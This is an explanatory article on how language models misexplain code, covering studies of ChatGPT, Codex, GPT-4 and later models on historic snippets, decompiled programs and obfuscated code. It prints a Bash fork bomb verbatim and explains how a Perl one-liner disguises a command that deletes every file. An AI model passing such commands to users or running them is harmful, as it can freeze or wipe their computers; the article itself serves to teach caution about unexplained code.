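# When language models explain code wrongly and with confidence

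## What an explanation of code claims and how it can be wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain in ordinary language what a piece of code does. Their explanations are often right, but sometimes they are fluent, specific and false. Users usually ask because they cannot easily read the code themselves, so they have little chance of noticing the error.

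People ask for explanations of code for many reasons. Programmers inherit code from colleagues, and whoever wrote an old payroll system may have retired. Security analysts have to work out what a malicious program does without documentation. Teachers can spend hours walking through each student's program, and larger classes take longer. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) hoped to reduce this work with machine-written explanations.

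In *Using GPT-3 to explain how code works* (2022), the software developer Simon Willison, an early enthusiast, called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 "shockingly effective" at explaining code. He gave it a piece of web-page code that he could not figure out. The first answer was a single sentence, so he asked how the code did that. After reading the fuller answer, he went back to the code and understood it. He then asked which of two database queries was more efficient, and why. GPT-3 picked one and gave a reason that Willison found convincing but very misleading, because he expected the database software to run the other query efficiently too. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out to him that the question was leading, because a model asked which of two things is better is very unlikely to reply that it makes no difference.

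### What a program is made of

Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it. Programmers divide most of it into functions. A function is a block of instructions with a name, and other parts of the program can run the block by using the name. It usually takes some input, through what programmers call parameters, and hands back a result. Here is a small one in the language Python:

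```
def average(numbers):
    # typical value, for the monthly report
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = len(ordered) // 2
    return ordered[middle]
```

The line that starts with `#` is a comment for human readers, and Python skips it. The next line sorts the numbers in ascending order. The line after that counts them, halves the count and drops any remainder. The last line returns the number at that position. Python counts positions from 0, so position 1 is the middle of a list of three numbers.

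The words `average`, `numbers`, `ordered` and `middle` are identifiers, names that the programmer chose. Python needs them only to tell one thing from another. Anyone can swap them for other names, so long as they do it consistently, and the program will behave exactly as before:

```
def f(a):
    b = sorted(a)
    c = len(b) // 2
    return b[c]
```

This is a semantics-preserving renaming, so the two versions behave the same when run. `sorted` and `len` keep their names because they are built into Python. A person reading the second version has to work from the operations alone, without the comment or the hints in four names.

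Much software reaches its users in a form that is harder to read than source code. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and drops the comments and generally the variable names. A disassembler turns machine code into assembly language, which has one readable line for each instruction. A line might copy a value, compare two values, or jump back to an earlier line if the first value is smaller. A decompiler reconstructs something that looks like source code, with loops and functions, but it usually has to fill in placeholder names such as `sub_401000` and `a1` because the originals are gone. Obfuscation is deliberately rewriting code so that it is hard to read but still does the same thing, for example by using meaningless or deceptive names, or by replacing a plain addition with a more complicated calculation that gives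 the same result. Companies obfuscate programs to protect them from copying, and malware writers do it to escape detection.

### Steps and purpose

A line-level description of `average` paraphrases its individual operations: it sorts the list, finds the halfway position and returns the number there. A purpose claim is instead a statement of what the code is for. The correct purpose claim is that the function finds the median, the middle value of a list.

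Suppose a model answers that the function "calculates the average of a list by adding up the numbers and dividing by how many there are". This fits the function's name and reads well, but it is false. Given the list 1, 2, 9, the function returns the median, 2, while the mean is 12 divided by 3, which is 4. One input is enough to expose the error, but not every input does. For the list 1, 2, 3, the median and the mean are both 2, so a reader who tried that list would be reassured. The name isn't exactly wrong, since people do use "average" loosely for the median, but the description of adding and dividing is wrong whichever meaning is intended.

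An explanation can describe a function's steps correctly and get its purpose wrong, or the reverse. It may correctly describe the sorting and the halfway position, then conclude that the result is the mean. Or it may wrongly say that the function sorts the numbers from largest to smallest, yet correctly conclude that a list of three gives its median. Even the correct purpose claim, that the function finds the median, leaves out that this holds only for lists of odd length. For the four numbers 1, 2, 9, 10, the function returns 9, but the textbook median is 5.5, halfway between the two middle values.

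Researchers who study how people learn to program drew this distinction long before language models could explain code. In *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Lister, Simon and colleagues (2006) asked 108 beginners to explain "in plain English" a loop that compares each number in a list with the next one. About a third gave the loop's purpose, which is to check whether the list is sorted. Half described how the code worked, often line by line, without stating its purpose. Seven of eight teachers gave the purpose. Researchers call the purpose answer "relational" and the step-by-step answer "multistructural", and Lister and colleagues note that either can be correct or incorrect. Later researchers added the categories "relational error" and "multistructural error" for faulty answers, as *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) recounts.

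Lister and colleagues discuss an exam question that shows how experts can go wrong with a purpose claim. The code steps backwards through two sorted lists, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, and adds one to a counter whenever it finds a match. It appears to count the elements the lists share, of which there are three. But the loop stops before it reaches the first position in either list, so the counter ends at 2. In an earlier study of 615 students, 65% gave the right answer and 21% chose 3. When Lister and colleagues put the question to eight computing teachers, five worked by grasping what the code was for, and two of those five got its behaviour wrong because they missed the early stop.

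The first models tended to explain code step by step. Sarsa and colleagues found that Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code, very rarely described code at a high level. It usually went line by line even when the prompt explicitly asked for a high-level description. Students may not have minded. In *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023), they preferred line-by-line explanations, which also seemed to be the kind that models wrote best. These explanations are somewhat safer, because a reader can check each sentence against its line. Most people want to know what the code is for, though, and a claim about that cannot be checked against any single line.

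### Misreading, guessing and inventing

Some false explanations misdescribe code that is there. Sarsa and colleagues give the example of a short function that fines drivers $200 for speeds above 120, $100 for other speeds above 100, and nothing otherwise. Codex explained that the $100 fine applies to speeds "more than 100 but less than 120" and that drivers below 100 go free. This is broadly right but omits a speed of exactly 120, which carries a $100 fine, and exactly 100, which carries none. Small errors like these were common. Codex's explanations covered 90% of the code, but only 67.2% of the explanation lines were correct, and most of the incorrect lines contained errors that a teaching assistant could easily fix.

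Willison's post also contains a misreading, in GPT-3's answer to a prompt that he presented as one that works really well. He had asked GPT-3 to explain every line of a settings file. The file calls a function named `defineConfig` and passes on the settings that the function returns, but GPT-3 wrote that the file passes on the function itself. GPT-3 correctly said that the file configures how a piece of software gets built, which was enough for someone who wanted only the general idea. The error would have misled someone about to write code that used the file.

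Guessing is different because the error comes from something other than the code's operations. The explainer sees a name or a familiar shape and reports what such code normally does. The false account of `average` is a guess from a name. The answer "3" in the exam question could well be a guess from a shape, since loops that compare two lists normally run to the end.

People also rely on surface features when they read code, mostly with good reason. Psychologists of programming call these features "beacons". Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, showed 45 programmers single lines of code and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The programmers gave the highest rating to the function's header, which contained the word `binarysearch`. They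 also rated lines with the descriptive names `high`, `low` and `mid` above the same operations written with `x`, `y` and `m`.

*Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) describes a small experiment that shows what happens when a beacon is misleading. Nine professional developers tried to explain six functions from widely used software libraries, with the function names hidden. Some saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and got the real names back in stages. For three of the functions, the names clearly helped developers understand the code faster. But the names in a function called `replaceChars` misled some of them. The function swaps individual characters. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it turns every e into i and every l into p, and returns "hippo". Four developers saw the parameter names `searchChars` and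 `replaceChars` from the start, and three of them said early on that the parameters made it clear the function did a plain search and replace, which would have returned "hiplo". One corrected himself after studying the code, but the other two kept to the wrong answer. Everyone who had started from single letters got it right. Four people is a tiny group, but they were experienced programmers reading production code, and half of the six functions turned out to have bad names even though Avidan and Feitelson had not picked them for that.

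A correct explanation can also rest on a guess. In Willison's first test, GPT-3 explained a pattern that sorts pieces of text into groups labelled `string`, `float`, `int`, `id` and `punct`. It replied that the `float` group "matches any text that looks like a floating point number", that the `int` group matches what looks like an integer, and so on. The labels were accurate and the explanation is more or less true, but most of it only restates the labels at greater length, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 used the pattern or only the labels.

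Another kind of error is invention, where the explanation describes code that does not exist. A model might add that `average` "first checks whether the list is empty and, if so, returns 0". This is believable because many careful programmers would write such a check, but the function has none, and an empty list makes it stop with an error. Sarsa and colleagues found a more obvious example from Codex. Asked about a beginner's exercise on rainfall figures, it wrote of "an initial and final node" and of variables "used to group the list of methods", which they classed as nonsensical.

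The wording of a false explanation rarely shows whether the model misread a line, described one that doesn't exist, or guessed from a name. "Adds up the numbers and divides" could come from the name `average` or from a misreading of the line that halves the count. An experimenter can find out more by renaming the identifiers and asking again. If the explanation changes although the program's behaviour has not, the model was relying on the names. A reader who only wants to know whether to believe the explanation can catch a misreading by checking it against the line it describes, and an invention by looking for the line and not finding it. A guess from a name may go unnoticed in a quick look at the code, because the name seems to support it. It is safer to run the function on an input chosen to test the explanation, or to have someone write new code from the description alone and compare how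 the two programs behave, which is called a round-trip check.

### Two meanings of "code hallucination"

Researchers use the word hallucination for plausible but unsupported content produced by a language model. In research on code, the word now mostly refers to faults in code that models *write*. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), for instance, classifies the use of a nonexistent library, or of a function or parameter that a real library lacks, as a library hallucination. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes code summaries in its scope, yet every example in its table of types is a defect in generated code, such as a call to a linear regression function that the numerical library NumPy does not have. Its search for papers on code used the terms "code generation", "code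 completion", "program synthesis" and the catch-all "code intelligence", but no term for summaries or explanations.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish hallucinations from ordinary errors. A fault is an ordinary error if a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it is based on, and a hallucination if the program relies on something that does not exist, which no debugging can fix. The study gave 17 models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, and one invented package name fooled 16 of the models. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code compiled and ran, and only the claims in its comments or accompanying text were wrong. These cases come close to false explanation, but the model had written both the code and the claims about it.

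In the other sense, a hallucinated description is a statement about existing code that the code does not support, presented as if it came from the code. *ReFEree* (2026), a paper on fact-checking code summaries, uses "hallucinated" in this sense and lists a wrongly described purpose as one type of hallucination.

A program that requires a missing library stops with an error the first time anyone runs it, but a false description of a working program causes no error. Anyone who believed the explanation of `average` will keep reading the medians it returns for the monthly report as means.

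## ChatGPT on a fork bomb and a disguised delete command, 2023

People also ask chatbots about commands they found online and are thinking of running. If the answer is wrong, they can lose their files. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, gave two such wrong answers in its early days. In one, it described a line that can freeze a computer as harmless. In the other, it mistook a line that deletes files for a beginner's exercise.

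The first answer comes from a test that two researchers at the American company PeopleTec published in January 2023. They showed ChatGPT 19 pieces of historic code and asked about each. The pieces came from a list that the online magazine Slate compiled in 2019 by asking computer scientists, historians and others which code had been most influential. Among them were a video game from 1961, part of an early web browser and a calculation from the paper that introduced Bitcoin. The researchers' transcripts don't support their conclusion that ChatGPT offered insight into the code in every case.

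### The fork bomb

One of the 19 is a single line for Bash, the program that carries out typed commands on most Linux computers. Programmers call such a program a shell. The line is a fork bomb, which keeps starting copies of itself until the computer can do nothing else. It first went on show at a museum in Frankfurt in 2002, as the work of the hacker and artist Jaromil. Slate printed it like this, and nobody should type it into a terminal:

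```
: ( ) { : | : & } ; :
```

The colon here is just a name. The Wooledge wiki's *I saw this command somewhere*, a page on a reference site for Bash users, gives the same program with a readable one:

```
bomb() {
    bomb | bomb &
}

bomb
```

The first three lines define a function called `bomb`, and the last line runs it. The function just runs itself twice. The upright bar is a pipe, which feeds the output of one command into another, and Bash starts both commands at once. The ampersand puts the pair in the background, so Bash does not wait for them to finish. Each call therefore starts two more calls and then ends. The number of calls doubles with each generation, reaching 1,024 after ten.

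The University of Greenwich's *Fork Bombs*, a teaching page, includes a version that stops after six generations. A test run produced 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 calls. The page also shows the settings of a Linux system that limits a user to 63,562 processes, or running programs, at a time. Without the stop, the fork bomb would exceed that limit in its sixteenth generation, which has 65,536 calls.

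In Bash, swapping `bomb` for a colon is a semantics-preserving renaming. It makes the line harder to read than a random letter would, because the shell already has a command called `:`, which does nothing. ChatGPT took every colon for that command. The researchers had asked only "what does this code do?", and ChatGPT went through the line piece by piece:

| Part of the line | What Bash does with it | What ChatGPT took it for |
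|---|---|---|
| first `:` | takes it as the name of a new function | a command that does nothing |
| `( )` | recognises that a function definition has begun | a subshell, which is a separate copy of the shell |
| `{ : \| : & }` | stores the function's body: run the function twice, in the background | the do-nothing command, run in the background and piped into itself |
| `;` | ends the definition | a separator between commands |
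| last `:` | runs the function | a command that does nothing |

ChatGPT concluded that the code "does not perform any meaningful actions" and would have no effect in a shell. Its descriptions of the individual symbols are mostly true of other Bash code. The colon is normally a do-nothing command, and brackets around a command normally start a subshell. But ChatGPT missed that a word followed by an empty pair of brackets defines a function. The rest of the answer follows from this misreading, because without a function the later colons have nothing to run.

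Someone who knew Bash could have spotted problems in the answer itself. ChatGPT described the line as a series of commands separated by semicolons, but the line has only one semicolon, and ChatGPT counted it as a command too. Bash also rejects an empty subshell, so if ChatGPT's reading were right, the line would have failed with an error message. To anyone else, the answer would have looked like a competent explanation, with the right technical terms in the right places.

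The spaces Slate put between all the symbols may have kept ChatGPT from recognising a well-known line, which usually circulates in a more compact form. Bash accepts the spaces, and ChatGPT doesn't seem to have received a garbled line, since its answer repeats every symbol in the correct order. Its conclusion is also correct in at least one shell, mksh, where the colon still does nothing after someone has defined a function with that name. According to the Wooledge wiki, the line works only in Zsh and in Bash's normal mode. Several other shells don't allow a colon as a function name. ChatGPT's answer included none of this, and its account of the brackets would be wrong in mksh too. Many Linux systems now also limit how many processes a user can start, so the line may do less damage than it once did.

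The researchers then asked, "could it be a fork bomb?" ChatGPT replied that it could, and correctly explained that a fork bomb creates processes until the system runs out of resources. But it still wrote that both commands in the pipe are the colon, "which does nothing", and then that this causes an infinite loop. Two commands that do nothing cannot cause a loop. ChatGPT had accepted the researchers' suggestion but kept the misreading that had just led it to the opposite conclusion.

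This is much like the leading question about two database queries that Willison put to GPT-3. The researchers didn't ask whether any of the harmless snippets could be a fork bomb, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have agreed to that too. Only a suspicious user would think to ask the follow-up question, and someone who had never heard of fork bombs would have stopped at the first answer.

### Answers already in the code or the question

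The fork bomb had no comment, descriptive name or hint in the first question. Most of the other snippets had at least one of these, and ChatGPT did better on them.

Some of the questions included strong hints. One snippet shows the bug that ruined a stock index in Vancouver in the early 1980s. The software rounded every result down instead of to the nearest value. The researchers quoted both versions of the line and asked how they could produce "drastically different output" over many additions. ChatGPT explained the two kinds of rounding correctly. Asked what this could do to an index, it answered that the reported value could be "slightly lower". The real index lost about half its value in under two years, as Slate recounts, because the software made the same small error thousands of times a day. ChatGPT's answer left out how the errors add up, although the researchers had mentioned the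 many additions in both questions.

Another question was how three lines of code would "be used to allocate wireless spectrum". ChatGPT said that they seemed to follow an "Exponential-Average Throughput" method, which divides up the spectrum according to how much data each user has received so far. That description is roughly right, but the method is called proportional fair scheduling. The code also computes an ordinary running average, in which all values count equally, rather than an exponential average, which gives recent values more weight.

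ChatGPT explained other snippets mostly from the names in them. The piece of the Mosaic browser is a function called `MakeImage`, with parameters such as `width`, `height` and `img_info`, and ChatGPT correctly said that it creates images. The excerpt is little more than a list of the function's variables and breaks off before the code does anything with them, so ChatGPT had little besides names and types to go on. But it also said that the function displays the image on the screen, which is a hallucination because no line in the excerpt does that. When the researchers asked whether one could build a web browser with the code, ChatGPT sensibly replied that this would take a great deal more.

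The Bitcoin snippet is a function named `AttackerSuccessProbability`, which takes two numbers, `q` and `z`. ChatGPT's one-sentence summary was that the function returns an attacker's probability of success based on `q` and `z`. This is correct, but it could have been written from the function's first line alone. The researchers then asked how the code would help in the blockchain, Bitcoin's shared record of transactions, which grows one block at a time. ChatGPT suggested that `z`, whose name gives no clue to its meaning, might be the number of attempts the attacker has made, but it is the number of blocks by which the attacker is behind.

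The 1961 game *Spacewar!* is written in an assembly language that few people can still read, but the excerpt starts with a comment saying that the routine "handles a non-colliding ship invisibly in hyperspace". ChatGPT's explanation began by repeating this almost word for word. The researchers then told it about the game and asked for a translation into Python. ChatGPT turned instructions that shift binary digits nine places to the right into `random.seed(9)`, which restarts Python's random number generator from a fixed point. It got the general idea of the routine from the comment but could not read the instructions.

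A Perl script gives the clearest example of how a model can rely on a label instead of reading the code. In the 1990s, people wore this script on T-shirts to protest American export controls on encryption. It carries out RSA, a widely used encryption method, in a few nearly unreadable lines, the first of which contains the words `export-a-crypto-system-sig` and `RSA-3-lines-PERL`. ChatGPT replied, correctly, that the script appeared to implement "some kind of cryptographic system" and was likely to encrypt or decrypt its input. It said it had inferred this partly from "the use of cryptographic functions", but the script doesn't call any. It passes its arithmetic to an ordinary calculator program. ChatGPT much more likely got its answer from the label, though it didn't mention the label or the name RSA.

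Later models also take such shortcuts. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to work through a Java program but took the formula from the function name `binomialCoefficient` instead.

Even with hints, ChatGPT made errors about what the code contained. One snippet, from a 1965 electronic mail program, prints instructions that include the words "IS THE FILE TO BE MAILED". ChatGPT described these instructions fairly well, although it mistook the language for a variant of COBOL. It was MAD, which programmers at MIT used in the 1960s. ChatGPT then translated the snippet into Python and said that it had left out a function called `CHNCOM` because its purpose was unclear, but the translation contains `CHNCOM`. When the researchers told it that the code belonged to an electronic mail system, ChatGPT agreed and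 added that `CHNCOM` "is not mentioned in the original code", although it had quoted `CHNCOM` from that code in its first answer. Anyone could have caught both errors by searching for `CHNCOM`.

In another case the researchers' questions seem to have led ChatGPT to invent a fault. The snippet reserves 26 places in memory for the word "yellow" and a marker for the end of the word, called a null terminator, which together need only seven. The researchers asked what might go wrong, then how an attacker could exploit the code, and finally whether ChatGPT could fix it in one line. Although most of the 26 places were empty, ChatGPT raised the number to 27 to solve "the issue of the array being too small to hold the null terminator". The researchers had accidentally left out one l in "yellow" when they copied the snippet, and ChatGPT's new line corrected the spelling without mentioning it.

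The researchers' claim that ChatGPT offered insight in every case is true only in a weak sense. Nearly all the answers contain something true, and someone who had never seen the code would have learned something from most of them. But the researchers did not mark the answers as right or wrong, and they counted the fork bomb among the successes. They wrote that ChatGPT could explain code that had no explanatory comments, although several of their snippets had comments or labels describing the code's purpose. Slate had published its list three years earlier with an explanation beside each snippet, so some of the answers may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The test would have been much more informative if the researchers had removed the comments, replaced the names and asked the same neutral question each time.

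### The disguised delete command

The security researcher Ian Coldwater tested ChatGPT on a trap and posted the results on Twitter. *A bit of perl trickery* (Pluimers, 2026) reproduces both of ChatGPT's answers. The trap is a line of code that has circulated for about two decades, partly as a rough way of teaching people not to run programs they don't understand. It starts with a harmless command that outputs "hello world" and pipes it into Perl. The Perl code that follows is almost entirely punctuation.

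*Understanding the meme perl oneliner* (2022) explains how the line works. The Perl code never reads the words "hello world", so they are only there to mislead. It first stores 16 punctuation characters, then replaces each one according to a table. An equals sign becomes an s, a closing square bracket becomes a y and a greater-than sign becomes a t, so the first four characters spell "syst". The full 16 spell `system`, Perl's instruction for running a shell command, followed by the command to delete every file on the computer. The last part of the line runs this text as code. The option that makes Perl do this is `ee`, and the writer of the line added an s in front, which only makes it look like the English word "see".

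When Coldwater asked ChatGPT what the line does, it answered that the line prints "hello world" in a very obfuscated way. It listed about ten operations, each with the characters that supposedly performed it. It claimed that the code increments a character, replaces others with a semicolon, adds some to the end of the string and shifts three of them to the left. The code does none of this. ChatGPT concluded that the code was "a clever way to write a 'hello world' program", though not a very readable or maintainable one.

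One item on ChatGPT's list correctly says that the code translates the string "using the given mapping". This step turns the punctuation into a delete command, but ChatGPT did not carry it out. Doing so would have produced the word `system` and a command that many Linux users know to be dangerous. Instead, ChatGPT wrote that the last step inserts "hello world". This was a plausible guess, because those were the only ordinary words in the line and printing "hello, world" is the traditional first exercise in programming.

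The detailed breakdown makes the answer more believable than a bare "it prints hello world" would have been, because it looks as if someone went through the code character by character.

Coldwater then tried a second version, in which the delete command is stored as encoded text. ChatGPT explained that the code unpacks a string and runs the result. It said the code's purpose was difficult to determine without more information, but that it appeared to be "a form of obfuscation or encryption". Coldwater complained that ChatGPT had just given up. The answer was still far better than the first, because a reader could learn from it that the code decodes hidden text and runs it, which is a reason to avoid the code. But ChatGPT again wrongly said that the command prints "hello world" to the screen. The pipe sends those words to Perl, which ignores them.

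ChatGPT had enough information to work out what the second version does. Someone replying to Coldwater replaced the instruction that runs the decoded text with one that prints it, which revealed the delete command. The command included an option missing from the first version, and the standard Linux delete command now refuses to erase the whole system without that option. On a modern computer, the first version might therefore fail, while the second could succeed if the user had sufficient privileges. ChatGPT was more cautious about the second, more dangerous version, but caution was not a reliable sign in these early answers, since it had also hedged its correct answer about the RSA script and stated its false answer about the fork bomb without hedging.

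### Newer models

These answers are outdated as evidence of how well language models read code. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*, which covers using models to reverse-engineer obfuscated programs, describes them as "very good at reading source code even without symbols", meaning without the original names. The fork bomb and the Perl line would not be much of a test for a current model, because explanations of both are easy to find online and the model could answer correctly from memory.

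Less famous shell scripts remained difficult for longer. In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people rate models' comments on Bash scripts of several lines. Only 28% of the comments by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 27% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025, got a perfect mark for correctness. That is a strict standard, and the study was meant to show the advantages of the researchers' own specialised model. But small errors can matter a great deal in a shell. Yu and colleagues give the example of a delete command applied to a variable, which is safe or dangerous depending on whether the variable is in quotation marks. If the variable holds the folder name `old photos`, the command with quotation marks deletes that folder. Without them, Bash splits the name at the space and deletes anything called `old` and anything called `photos`.

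## Codex and later models questioned about decompiled and obfuscated programs

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program operates. People who reverse engineer malware or old factory controllers rarely have the comments and names that helped ChatGPT with the historic snippets. Pearce, Tan and colleagues had already removed these aids step by step, questioning Codex at each step, in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (2022).

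Each prompt began with a label for the programming language C, followed by the whole program, a divider and one question. The prompts did not include Codex's earlier answers, so a mistake in one answer could not affect the next.

### The file-deleting server

Their running example is a program of fewer than 60 lines, without comments, that waits for another computer to connect over a network. If a message starts with `d`, the program treats the rest as the path of a folder and deletes the files in it. If a message starts with `q`, the program quits. Pearce and colleagues asked Codex for the purpose of four versions:

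| Version | Programmer's names still in the code | Codex's answer |
|---|---|---|
| original source | all, including the function name `del_in_dir` | "It is a server that can delete files in a directory." |
| source with random names | none (`del_in_dir` became `xheekxwdkm`) | "To remove files in a directory." |
| decompiled | function names only | "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine." |
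| decompiled after removal of all names | none (`del_in_dir` became `FUN_001012c9`) | the same backdoor answer |

They marked the first two answers right and the last two wrong. Missing names cannot fully explain the errors, because Codex was right about the version with random names and wrong about a version that still contained `del_in_dir`. All four versions also kept the names of C's standard functions, including `remove`, which deletes a file. But the decompiled code looked different, with variables such as `local_418`, hexadecimal (base-16) numbers and safety checks that the compiler had added.

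A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer. Codex's answer is plausible because many backdoors, like this program, wait for a connection and then obey short commands. Pearce and colleagues say the program could be part of ransomware. But Codex's answer doesn't mention that the program deletes files, which is the only harm it can do. Whoever connects to it cannot read files, copy them or start another program, as an intruder would normally want to. An analyst who believed the answer might start looking for stolen data when the urgent job was to rescue the backups.

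The code doesn't mention a victim either. Codex had also used that word about the original source, in a trial set to give more random answers. Its reply began "In a victim's perspective". It seems to have associated this kind of program with attacks even before the code was decompiled.

Codex correctly identified the function that deletes files in the version without names when asked whether there was one. When asked which commands the decompiled server accepts, it listed `d`, `q` and a nonexistent `r` command that it said runs a file. It left out `r` when the question said that there were two commands.

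The marking also had problems. For the original source, Pearce and colleagues accepted the answer that the server listens on port 8080, the number in the code. But the program never puts the two bytes of that number into the order that networks use, so on an ordinary PC it would listen on port 36895. In a larger test, Codex's statements of purpose got worse as they randomised more of the names. A computer marked an answer right only if it contained the word "delete", so "To remove files in a directory", which they had accepted earlier, would have failed. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from Codex choosing a different verb once the name `del_in_dir` was gone.

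Their second example was a PID controller, a standard method for keeping something like an oven at a set temperature. Given the decompiled version without names, Codex said that the program printed the values of x³ + x² + x + 1. When asked which mathematical function the code contained, it said the sine of an angle. Yet when given true-or-false statements, Codex correctly accepted that the code implements a PID controller and rejected that it does not. It was also easy to mislead. When asked whether the controller had a "wind-up guard", a limit on one of its running totals, Codex said yes for every version, though none had one.

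### What guessing would score

To test Codex on a larger scale, Pearce and colleagues wrote 14 small programs, eight related to security and six to industrial control, and added some real malware. They listed things a program might do, such as deleting files or encrypting data. For each item, they asked Codex to judge two statements separately as true or false: that the code does this, and that it does *not*. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so always answering "true" gets exactly half the questions right, and guessing at random gets half right on average.

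Codex answered 72,754 of 136,260 questions correctly, or 53%. The total combines four quite different tests:

| Test | Questions | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| true/false on the PID controller, to find the best settings | 51,840 | 28,630 | 55.2% |
| true/false on the 14 small programs | 50,400 | 25,048 | 49.7% |
| true/false on real malware | 4,320 | 2,036 | 47.1% |
| true/false and short answers on two programs with random names | 29,700 | 17,040 | 57.4% |

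In the main quiz on the 14 programs, Codex got 152 fewer answers right than expected from coin flips. More than a third of all the questions come from the search for good settings, which used a single program. Only the last test included questions such as "what is the port number?", where a guess would almost never be right, so the 57% score on that test is better evidence of some ability than the other scores.

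Codex's accuracy varied between questions in ways the averages don't show. Asked about a program that only lists the contents of a folder, Codex nearly always recognised that it does not use a network, whether the statement it had to judge was positive or negative. But when the statements were about AES, a common encryption method, Codex was right nine times out of ten on the positive one and only twice on the negative one. It had mostly answered "false" to both, so its score on the positive statement alone would have wrongly suggested that it knew the answer.

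Pearce and colleagues found it "astonishing" that Codex did as well as it did without special training, but concluded that such models were not yet ready for reverse engineering. The result is dated, because Codex was much weaker than any model analysts would use today.

### Obfuscated source code

By 2024, models explained ordinary code far better. In *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Fang, Miao and colleagues (2024) removed the comments from programs in C, Python and JavaScript and asked five models what the code did. Four graduate students read the code and judged that 97.4% of the explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4 were correct. GPT-4 scored 87% on obfuscated versions of the JavaScript programs.

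The two figures come from different procedures, so the gap between them is only approximate. For the obfuscated code, GPT-4 itself compared each new explanation with one the students had approved and decided whether the two described roughly similar programs. Fang and colleagues warn that this method is unreliable without manual checks. Replacing the names did little harm to the explanations, but moving parts of a program into WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run, did much more.

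Some of GPT-4's errors were wrong associations. It said that a Python file for stock-market data used pandas, a popular data library. The file did not import pandas, but it did import two libraries that often appear alongside it. GPT-4 also recognised 22 of 100 winning programs from a contest for unreadable C code, but got the details wrong. For example, it called the 2015 "Best Handwriting" winner the "Best One-Liner". When Fang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for readable versions of the 100 programs, only four of its rewrites compiled and gave the right output.

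Fang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, an older model, about 11,000 lines of decompiled code from WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospitals and companies in 2017. GPT-3.5 correctly reported that one function tries to open a strange web address, stops if it succeeds and otherwise carries on. It suggested that the function might be checking for a network connection. The function was actually the "kill switch" that stopped the program wherever the address answered, and a security researcher slowed the outbreak by registering the address. Fang and colleagues counted this among the correctly extracted behaviours, although GPT-3.5 had described the function's steps without identifying its purpose.

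In *The Code Barrier* (April 2025), Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues tested how accurately 13 models described solutions to 250 Java programming problems, before and after obfuscating each solution in three ways. Renaming the variables lowered the share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 percentage points on average, and adding code that does nothing lowered it by about 6. Encrypting the numbers and pieces of text, so that the program has to decode them as it runs, lowered it by 21.4. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the encrypted versions, describing 58.8% of them accurately, almost 20 points below its score on the original programs.

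These scores are an imperfect measure of how well each model describes obfuscated code. According to the paper, each model rewrote the obfuscated program in readable form and GPT-4o then described the rewrite, whereas the models described the plain code themselves. GPT-4o may therefore have raised a weak model's score or misread a good rewrite.

Nikiema and colleagues also tested for hallucination, but they counted only descriptions unrelated to programming, so they would not have counted a confident false account of what a program does. GPT-4o produced no unrelated descriptions, while StarChat, a model built for code, produced them in 55 to 78% of cases. The 13 problems on which every model failed had unusually short solutions, which suggests that dense code is harder to describe than long code.

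Models sometimes do better when code loses its original names. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), several small models scored highest on slightly obfuscated code rather than on the original. The model in *Decaf* (2026), which turns decompiled functions back into C, did better on real functions when their names were removed. The paper suggests that the model may rely on the function name as a shortcut.

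### Five recurring errors

In May 2025, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, looked closely at how models go wrong. They took one small C function, obfuscated it in several ways and gave the disassembly to eight commercial models. The function divides its input by 4 and uses the remainder to choose one of four formulas. All four contain the same large constant, which is `0xBAAAD0BF` in hexadecimal. The researchers sorted the errors into five patterns:

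| Pattern | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| predicate misinterpretation | a condition that always has the same result | GPT-4o took a test that always succeeds for a way out of the program |
| structural mapping | which calculation belongs to which case | Grok 2 found all four formulas but matched three to the wrong remainders |
| control flow misinterpretation | the order in which instructions run | DeepSeek R1 repeated a calculation that runs once |
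| arithmetic transformation | the calculation itself | Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed a constant that affects the result |
| constant propagation | fixed numbers | DeepSeek R1 inserted `0xDEADBEEF`, a programmers' joke number that was not in the code |

The first pattern starts with a test that the obfuscator inserted many times. The program multiplies a stored whole number x by x − 1. If the product is even, or if a second number y is below 10, the program continues. Otherwise it enters an endless loop. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is always even too. The program therefore always continues, and a reader can ignore the test, y and the loop.

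GPT-4o first misinterpreted passing the test as ending the program. Its final version correctly labelled the loop as fake, but replaced all four formulas with an empty function and the comment "Perform real program operations". DeepSeek R1 misread the same test, "y is below 10", to mean that the calculation runs ten times. For the input 5, the original function returns 40, but DeepSeek R1's version feeds the 40 back in for nine more rounds and ends with a different number.

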